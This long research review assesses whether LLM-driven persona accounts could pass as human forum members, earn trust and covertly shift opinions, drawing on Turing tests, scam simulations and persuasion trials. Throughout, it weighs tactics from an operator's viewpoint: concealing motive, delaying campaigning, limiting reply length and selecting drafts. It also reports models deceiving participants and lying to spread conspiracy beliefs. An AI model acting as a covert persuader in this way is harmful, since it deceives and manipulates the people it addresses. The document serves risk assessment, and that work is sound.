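Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, ran an early experiment in which people mixed with bots for days. On a server running Mastodon, social network software that resembles X, they placed 30 bots built from ten personas and three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2). The experiment had three four-day rounds, and 26 students each joined one or two of them to discuss world news with the other accounts. The students knew that some accounts were bots but not how many. After each round they ticked the accounts they believed to be bots, and across 36 survey forms they classified 42 per cent of accounts correctly.

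The 42 per cent accuracy is worse than a coin toss mostly because of the scoring. Accounts left unticked counted as judged "human", and participants ticked fewer than a quarter of the bots as bots. Each round had 30 bots and an average of twelve people, so ticking every account would have scored about 70 per cent and ticking none about 30 per cent. The result therefore reflects reluctance to accuse more than inability to recognise a bot, and that reluctance would also help a real persona account.

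The students also played assigned personas, using the same descriptions the bots had received, which made the bots harder to pick out. But the bots had no memory of earlier conversations, which should have made them easier to catch. The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model. One of the two personas that participants identified least often was based on Jenna Abrams, although the ranking of individual personas is uncertain because there were so few participants.

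In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) later showed excerpts from the same discussions to 1,095 people who had not taken part. These readers also scored 42 per cent, so joining in seems to have given the students no advantage. The readers felt less comfortable with posts they believed came from bots.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from live conversation. In this test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is the person. If interrogators choose the program half the time, they cannot tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website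 that supplies paid research participants. They then ran 396 games of fifteen minutes with 205 more people from Prolific. Some models received a character to play, and others received only basic instructions. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Program | Chosen as the human: undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
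|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a character | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, when prompted to play a character, as the human more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen argue that people compare a witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and that a program can fit that idea of a human better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude to be an AI. The scores may change as people's expectations of AI change.

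The interrogators' most common method was small talk, which they used in 61 per cent of games. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to trick the program into dropping its instructions, and questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Forum members mostly talk about ordinary things and share experiences, so their everyday conversation is one of the least effective tests of a persona account.

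### From short tests to months of membership

All of these participants knew that they might be looking at a machine. Forum members usually have no such warning and start by assuming that an account belongs to a person, so a persona account should be safer in a real community than in a test. This advantage may be smaller than it appears, because general suspicion of AI could reduce an account's influence even if nobody identified it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites an experiment in which warnings about possible AI authorship did not significantly improve people's accuracy but did lower their trust in what they read.

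A forum is also less demanding than a Turing test because the account can take hours to answer, ignore an awkward question or leave a thread. A program in a Turing test has to keep talking to someone who is trying to catch it. If an employee chooses among several drafts, other users will probably find it even harder to tell that a model wrote the posts.

The more text an account produces, the harder it is to pass as human. Jones and Bergen's longer games give slight evidence of this, because LLaMa played the same character in both the shorter and longer versions. Among Prolific participants, its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent when the time limit tripled, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both are what one would expect if more time helps the interrogator. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or several hours would be a better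 guide to long-running deception.

A long posting history could help a suspicious reader far more than ten extra minutes of chat. Suppose that a classifier is right about 75 per cent of single replies, near the middle of Pagan and colleagues' range, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about most of 21 replies from one account is

Σ C(21, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(21−k), summed from k = 11 to 21, ≈ 0.994.

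Real errors are not independent, since a style that fools the classifier once will tend to fool it again, so the true gain would be smaller. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples of model output, which a forum member would not normally have. And if only one account in a hundred were a persona, about four in ten accusations would still be false at 99.4 per cent accuracy. (Platforms' own automated detection is a separate matter.)

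A reader who can only guess whether a single post was written by a human, and so is right half the time, will do no better after reading 900 posts by the same author. A long posting history risks exposing a persona account mainly when a reader has some skill or a suitable tool, and a reason to look.

Having many readers also makes the account more likely to be detected. A Turing test has one interrogator, but a busy forum may have thousands of members, some of whom use language models every day. The evidence conflicts on how much that experience helps. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* found that it does, but Jones and Bergen found no link between how often people used chatbots and how well they identified them. This may be because articles offer more clues than brief, casual messages. A reader who detects the persona also has to convince the other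 members. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that when Amazon reviewers call a book AI-generated, they may have recognised real signs or may be mistaken. Members who have seen false accusations may give a persona the benefit of the doubt.

Shared background probably also helps a community detect fake members. The undergraduates, who could ask about campus slang and places to eat, judged the programs human less often than the Prolific participants did. But they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question, so they may just have been better interrogators. They still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 per cent of games.

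Months of contact also give the account time to learn. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) built agents that remembered one another, received likes and dislikes, and adjusted their behaviour from round to round. The agents formed stable ties, but only with other agents, so the study is weak evidence that an account could win over people.

A persona account that posts harmlessly among inattentive readers could probably pass as human for a long time, since most people cannot recognise model text even when they try. The risk of detection rises sharply once someone reads its history carefully, and an account that starts arguing for its operator's views gives its opponents a reason to do so.

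## Earning trust before trying to persuade

Passing as human lets an account stay in a community, but it doesn't give members a reason to care about its opinions. An operator who spends months on harmless posts before raising a political subject expects this good conduct to make the account's arguments more persuasive. If it doesn't, a week-old account would be just as persuasive, and the months of posting would only give suspicious readers more material to search.

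### Three theories from the 1950s

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to either a source most of them trusted or one most of them distrusted. One article, on whether it was yet possible to build an atomic submarine, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Right after reading, students had moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6 per cent when it was not. They learned about as many facts from either source.

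The main analysis covers only 61 students, each of whom read four articles. None of the articles came from an unknown author, so, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledge, the analysis cannot separate the benefit of a trusted name from the harm of a distrusted one. A persona account that skipped the months of trust-building would be unknown to its readers rather than distrusted like *Pravda*, so the gain from trust is probably smaller than the 16-point gap.

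Four weeks later the gap had gone. Net change had fallen to about 12 per cent for the trusted sources and risen to about 14 per cent for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people remember an argument but stop connecting it with its source. Psychologists call the delayed gain for a distrusted source the sleeper effect. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a 2004 synthesis that found the effect reliable under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. A persona's good reputation may therefore affect what readers do immediately, such as agreeing in a reply, more than what they believe a month later. But the account's name appears beside every new post, which could remind readers why they trusted it.

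In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a one-sided kind of trust they called parasocial interaction, in which television viewers feel they personally know a host who has never heard of them. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of a viewer who trusts a familiar news anchor's account of events over a stranger's, and notes that Horton and Wohl relied on observation, not experiment. Schiappa (2005), in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, connects their idea with the contact hypothesis, which holds that personal contact between groups can reduce prejudice under the right conditions. If one-sided contact works similarly, a well-liked character could change attitudes without making an argument. People who read a forum without posting might become attached to a regular, even if the regular never replies to them.

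*Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) offers the theory that best fits a forum. It tries to explain how leaders can both follow a group's norms and change them. Hollander proposed that members earn idiosyncrasy credit, a store of good impressions that lets them depart from the group's expectations to some extent without being punished. Members gain credit by conforming early and by being good at whatever the group does, and lose it through deviation or poor performance. When the balance reaches zero, the group no longer regards the person as a member. Credit is specific to each group, so standing in a gardening forum would not count in a political one.

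Hollander also proposed that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation. But he warned that credit does not necessarily bring influence, since the others may let a member dissent and still ignore what the member says.

He tested the theory in an experiment published in 1960. Small groups of engineering students worked through fifteen rounds of a joint decision task with a confederate, who posed as one of them and was right in most rounds. The confederate broke the group's agreed procedures at different stages. The groups adopted more of the confederate's suggestions as the rounds went on, and breaking the rules reduced the confederate's influence less after a period of conformity than at the start. This supports the idea of conforming first and dissenting later, but the confederate was recommending moves in a game, where the students could see whether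 the choices worked, and was not asking them to give up a political belief.

### Does a good record make a model more persuasive?

Learning whether past advice was right matters a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on whether a model's past accuracy affects its later persuasiveness. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

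The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
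| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants who learned the right answers trusted an accurate model much more than an inaccurate one. Those who did not learn them gave no extra weight to a good record. The third experiment provides the strongest evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random and the model had to talk people out of a correct answer that they felt sure of. (The 10-point advantage for the model that had always been wrong is small enough to be chance.)

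A persona that argued about politics from the start would have little chance to build a record that people could check, because nobody announces the right answer to most political questions. It could build one in a forum about car repair or cooking, where people can see whether advice works. The experiments did not test whether people would then give more weight to its views on a different subject, such as immigration.

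Trust in the model also started high. In the second experiment, its success rate without feedback showed no systematic change from the first conversation to the last. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting an adviser and lose that trust when they see errors. However, in an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, a good record raised the model's success rate from 74 to 90 per cent. If people mostly start out trusting, a long period of good conduct may do more to prevent suspicion than to make an account more persuasive.

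The human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record, which could mean that an account posing as human would gain little from one too. In the fourth experiment, 94 per cent of the people who talked to the model recognised it as an AI, although nobody had told them. But participants who mistook a human adviser for an AI were no easier to persuade than those who did not. The human advisers may simply have argued less well, and a model posing as a person would not have that weakness.

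### A week of trust-building over WhatsApp

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied a model that posed as a person and tried to earn trust before making a request. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks or months and then press them to put money into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. They mapped one division of about 300 people, where 87 per cent of the staff found victims and built trust. The gangs left the final stage, taking the money, to senior specialists. This suggests that the gangs think trust is worth a great deal of work, though they could be wrong.

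The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 in the main study, but ten of the 32 withdrew for lack of time or interest. The remaining 22 were fourteen women and eight men from twelve countries, aged from 18 to over 65. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people for seven days, but one of the two was a language-model agent.

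Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each partner on WhatsApp, without calls, voice messages or video. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work. The agent had a similar invented biography and used daily summaries to remember earlier conversations. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app as a stand-in for the fake investment platform.

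The researchers measured trust in an exit survey, averaging three established questionnaires into one score. The model scored higher than the human partner overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if there were no real difference), on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on feeling connected (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale designed for online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were less certain. Participants sent the model 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and several described it as a good listener or pleasant company.

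In the final test, 46 per cent of the 22 participants (ten people) installed the app that the model recommended, and 18 per cent (four people) installed the one that the human recommended. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a standard exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If only two of them did, it gives p = 0.11. Some participants may also just have preferred the model's app, which was a productivity tool, to the human's, which was a puzzle game.

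The agent made mistakes that might be expected to expose a long-lived persona. It forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, but participants accepted ordinary excuses about being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Guessing would have been right about 11 times, so the participants had evidently noticed real clues without acting on them. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, but hindsight alone would not tell people which partner to name. Forum members might also fail to act on such clues until somebody makes an accusation.

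Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and mostly from a university, that seven days is short compared with a real scam, and that participants had to keep chatting. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. They consider the study's human partners weaker than experienced scammers, so the model's lead does not mean it would beat a professional.

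For a persona account, the study's most important gap is that nobody received the request on the first day. It compares two partners after a week each, and the more attentive one might have got more people to install an app even within the first hour. The study provides good evidence that a model can make people trust an invented person, but very little on whether the week of building trust made them comply.

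### Weeks and months with a chatbot

Larger trials have followed people's relationships with chatbots they knew were AI. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, participants felt slightly closer to the model, found it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to follow its advice.

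The researchers also varied the information the model had about each user. One version had access to earlier sessions, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Closeness grew at the same rate with all three. Familiarity alone seems to explain most of the increase, which would make building trust easier for an operator, because the account would not need to store much about each person. But every participant received advice throughout the week, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of getting used to the daily surveys.

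*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. According to Akbulut and colleagues, relationship-seeking behaviour had some effects on attachment. Access to earlier chats made people see the model more as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more likeable or engaging.

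Attachment and persuasion are different outcomes, and few studies measure both over time. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations over several sessions, addresses the complaint that existing studies often measure opinion once, right after a single exposure. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested a warm manner and answers tailored to the user's situation, two features that designers might expect to build trust. Neither had a significant effect on trust, and on their own they made the assistant less persuasive. They also changed the length and readability of the answers, which may explain part of that result.

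The closest test of a long relationship followed by quiet persuasion came in November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For the first four weeks it behaved normally, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

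Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A third group used the normal chatbot throughout, then had one openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot inside a survey. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden persuasion grew stronger over time.

Prior trust made little detectable difference. Participants who had trusted the chatbot before the persuasion began moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Velez and colleagues also did not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the chatbot may have differed in other ways. The result is compatible with a modest benefit from trust, but it rules out the idea that three months of daily usefulness makes people accept whatever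 an assistant inserts into the conversation.

The effect was weak largely because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject. Adjusting for those participants roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still far below the effect of the open conversation. A persona account has more freedom than an assistant to bring up a subject, since it can start a thread about it. But it can't count on the same regular contact, because forum members, unlike the study's participants, aren't paid to talk to it ten times a week.

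### From private trust to a public forum

In all these studies, each person talked to a partner who answered everything they wrote. A forum account addresses many people at once and may never talk to most of them. The model in the WhatsApp experiment seems to have gained trust largely because its replies were attentive, and that advantage might disappear in public. But the credit Hollander described comes from a group, and people who have never talked to an account can see how the regulars treat it. Viewers can also become attached to television hosts who pay them no attention.

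Some feelings carry over from one setting to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a month-long study, people's feelings about their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. But both settings were private conversations with what people knew were AIs, so the finding only slightly supports the idea that someone who liked an account in private messages would give more weight to its public posts.

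Trust also helps only when people recognise the account. Many platforms fill their feeds with posts from strangers, and someone who reads a single post can't tell whether its author has spent a year being helpful. Building trust is mostly wasted there, and an operator might do better with many new accounts. It matters more in a small forum where the same people meet every day. Readers may not need to know an account's history if the platform summarises it with a badge or a score. The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment reacted to a name at the end of an article, but a score is a much weaker signal than a name like Oppenheimer's. The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView gained reputation points from other users, but showing whether such points make an account more persuasive would require comparing old and new accounts that make the same argument.

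Switching from ordinary conversation to campaigning may be the hardest part. A friendly regular who suddenly starts campaigning departs from what the group expects, and in Hollander's terms could quickly use up a year's credit. Hollander thought that established members lose less credit for each deviation, which would give the persona some protection. But he also thought that a leader's status depends on the group believing that the leader sincerely wants to belong. If members suspected that a persona had joined in order to campaign, it would fail that condition however much credit it had.

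An account could instead change gradually, or include some politics from the beginning, as Jenna Abrams did. The problem then is suspicion, which Velez and colleagues' chatbot aroused even though it never campaigned and its hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation. Participants rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the normal version, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Their stated trust did not fall, so they had not rejected the chatbot, but it had changed their opinions very little. A persona that argued more openly would probably persuade more people in each conversation but lose trust faster, and no experiment has yet measured whether a long good record improves that trade-off.

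## How far conversations with a model change opinions, and for how long

Most research on persuasion by language models has studied open argument, in which a person discusses one question with a model for around ten minutes. Velez and colleagues found that this kind of argument moved participants much further than hidden persuasion did. A persona account might get similar results when it drew someone into a long argument. But most of its influence would have to come from posts that people read in passing, and far fewer experiments have tested the effect of such posts.

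### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model, and rate the statement again. The researchers decide at random who talks to a model that argues for a position and who joins a control group that discusses something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

effect = average final rating (persuaded group) − average final rating (control group).

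A positive number means opinions moved towards the model's side. The control group is needed because ratings also change for other reasons. In one experiment on conspiracy theories, belief fell by about 3 per cent among people who had talked about something else. To measure persistence, researchers contact both groups again weeks or months later and repeat the calculation.

Studies report effects in different units, which makes them easy to misread. Some use points on the 0 to 100 scale. Others divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary in the sample, or count how many people end up on the model's side. For example, Velez and colleagues' open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. They estimate that the same conversation would have shifted a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage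 points.

### The main experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second.

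*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had reported inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

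Models can also spread conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory, and participants rated them as more informative than models that argued against it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the increase in belief, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

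*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how conversations with a model change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. They could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, over nine minutes. The average persuasive set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

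In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed support for candidates more than video advertisements usually do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with an advertisement directly. Conversations with four models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. A conversation takes much longer than a video, so the comparison does not separate the models' skill from the extra time.

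*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Each group below competed for cash bonuses.

| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
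| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to debaters' message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an unrestricted model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

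These results seem to contradict *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models and people were, on average, almost equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.09). But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the meta-analysis pooled only seven studies from 2023 to 2025, whose results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. The newer experiments used stronger models in live conversation, so they are the better guide to what an operator could use now.

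### What makes a model more persuasive

Models persuade best when they make many factual claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, telling models to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to use moral appeals or "deep canvassing", which includes personal stories and sympathetic listening, worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

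In the 2026 experiments, researchers tested this explanation by limiting the length and speed of the model's replies. Without limits, the model wrote 294 words per reply in under a second and made about 37 claims per conversation. When held to roughly the debaters' 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The limits lowered people's ratings of the model's arguments more than their ratings of how well it understood them, which also suggests that information matters more than warmth.

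The restricted model is probably the better comparison for a persona account. An account that immediately answers every comment with 300 words of facts will not pass as an ordinary member of most forums. Participants rated the restricted model as more human than the unrestricted one, so an operator who wants an account to seem human may have to give up about 4 of the 14 points. But the time limit matters less on a forum, and some communities welcome long posts.

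Other studies complicate the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave models the same fact-based instruction in August 2025 and found no overall benefit. The instruction clearly reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and the other three models' gains were small enough to be chance. They tested only two issues, while the 2025 British study tested hundreds, but their result shows that one instruction will not suit every model. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) traced part of a model's advantage to its frequent use of words that express complete conviction. In the 2026 British experiments, however, the models used fewer such words than their human rivals and were still more persuasive.

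The accuracy of a model's claims seems to matter little for their immediate effect on opinions. When GPT-4o followed the fact-based instruction in the 2025 experiments, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. False claims are probably a by-product of making so many claims. They could still mislead people, since participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

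Larger models persuade somewhat better. Across the 2025 experiments, every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so the predicted gain from a model trained with C₂ instead of C₁ is

1.6 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁) points.

A hundredfold increase in model scale would add about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing drafts this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, which made it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. An operator whom a developer stopped from running persona accounts on its best model might therefore still have a persuasive one.

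### Personalisation

A common fear is that a model could use personal information to find the argument most likely to persuade each individual. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short debates with either a person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had basic social and demographic information about the participant. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. In the 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, GPT-4's lead over humans without the information was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

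Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit. They tried giving the model each person's initial rating and written reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using such details to select its replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, while Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a personalised model with a human. Salvi and colleagues' model had a clear lead over humans with personalisation and an unclear lead without it, but this does not establish that personalisation made the difference. Their estimate is also imprecise, since the 95 per cent interval for the increase in odds runs from 26 to 161 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study gives more reliable evidence that personal data help a little.

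This may be because a model can already respond to what the other person says in a conversation. The model in Costello and colleagues' study worked from each believer's own account of the evidence, which was probably more useful than knowing their age or income. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used an assistant to provide its summary of their preferences, and the hidden persuasion still had little effect. An operator would therefore gain little from compiling files on a forum's members, whose posts already show what they think and why.

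### Knowing that the partner is an AI

A persona account conceals that a model writes its posts and that its operator wants to change people's minds. Concealing the model seems to matter less. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and their belief in conspiracy theories still fell. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that belief also fell when people thought the model was human. In the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The effects were large under all these conditions, so posing as human is unlikely to make an argument much more persuasive, though it does let the account take part in the discussion.

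People's opinions change less when they are warned that a model may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that argued against their political views. Some first read a short notice that such models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference, and their trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

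An operator who hides the motive avoids this loss as long as nobody suspects it. Another member's accusation that the account is a propaganda bot might have the same effect as the notice, but none of these experiments tested a warning from a fellow user, or one that came after months of acquaintance.

But people who notice that someone is trying to persuade them can still be persuaded. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, yet the open chatbot changed their opinions far more than the hidden persuasion did. Orchinik and Rand's notice told people before the conversation that the facts might be selective, which may have led them to discount what they read. People who only notice that a partner is arguing a case may still accept the evidence.

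### How long the change lasts

Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment that resembles quiet steering more closely than most experiments do. In the third week of their study, before the hidden persuasion about basic income began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

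| Experiment | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues (2026) | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Candidates and a ballot measure | over 1 month | about a third |
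| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The study in the last row has the longest follow-up. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, the models' effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, a model persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

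Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers want to hear. Still, a lasting effect of 1.9 points is small. An operator who shifted people's opinions in January would have little of that gain left by the autumn.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than the others, perhaps because of the subject. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was false may never find a better one, whereas news, friends and political parties keep giving people reasons to return to an old political opinion. This is a guess, but if it is right, an operator who spreads falsehoods cannot count on their effects lasting as long, because other people will keep telling the 

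targets the truth. Costello and colleagues (2026) found that a later correction reversed the belief their models had created.

### From a paid conversation to a forum thread

Participants in these experiments were paid to read and reply, and most knew they were in a study. According to Nature Asia (2025), those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Forum members, by contrast, can scroll past a post or leave it unanswered. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, participants continued for an average of five exchanges beyond the required two without extra pay. This shows that some people will keep talking about politics with a model, but they had already chosen to take a survey.

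Most members of a forum read far more than they write, so they encounter the account's argument as a fixed text. The 2025 British experiments tested this format with a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. A conversation with the model was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points and had most of the conversation's effect. But the participants had agreed to read the message, and they saw no replies to it. On a forum, opponents can reply to the account in front of the same readers.

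It is also doubtful that the people an account persuades will pass its argument on. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the 2026 study to write mock social media posts after the conversation. Debunking a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but promoting one had little effect on them, even though it had raised participants' belief in the theory. An account may need to win over many members before their own posts start to change.

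In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than persuasion in a conversation. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to this technology, so if it worked outside the laboratory there should be evidence by now. This argument has some force for open campaigns, which leave public results, but less for covert accounts, because their effect on beliefs is hard to measure.

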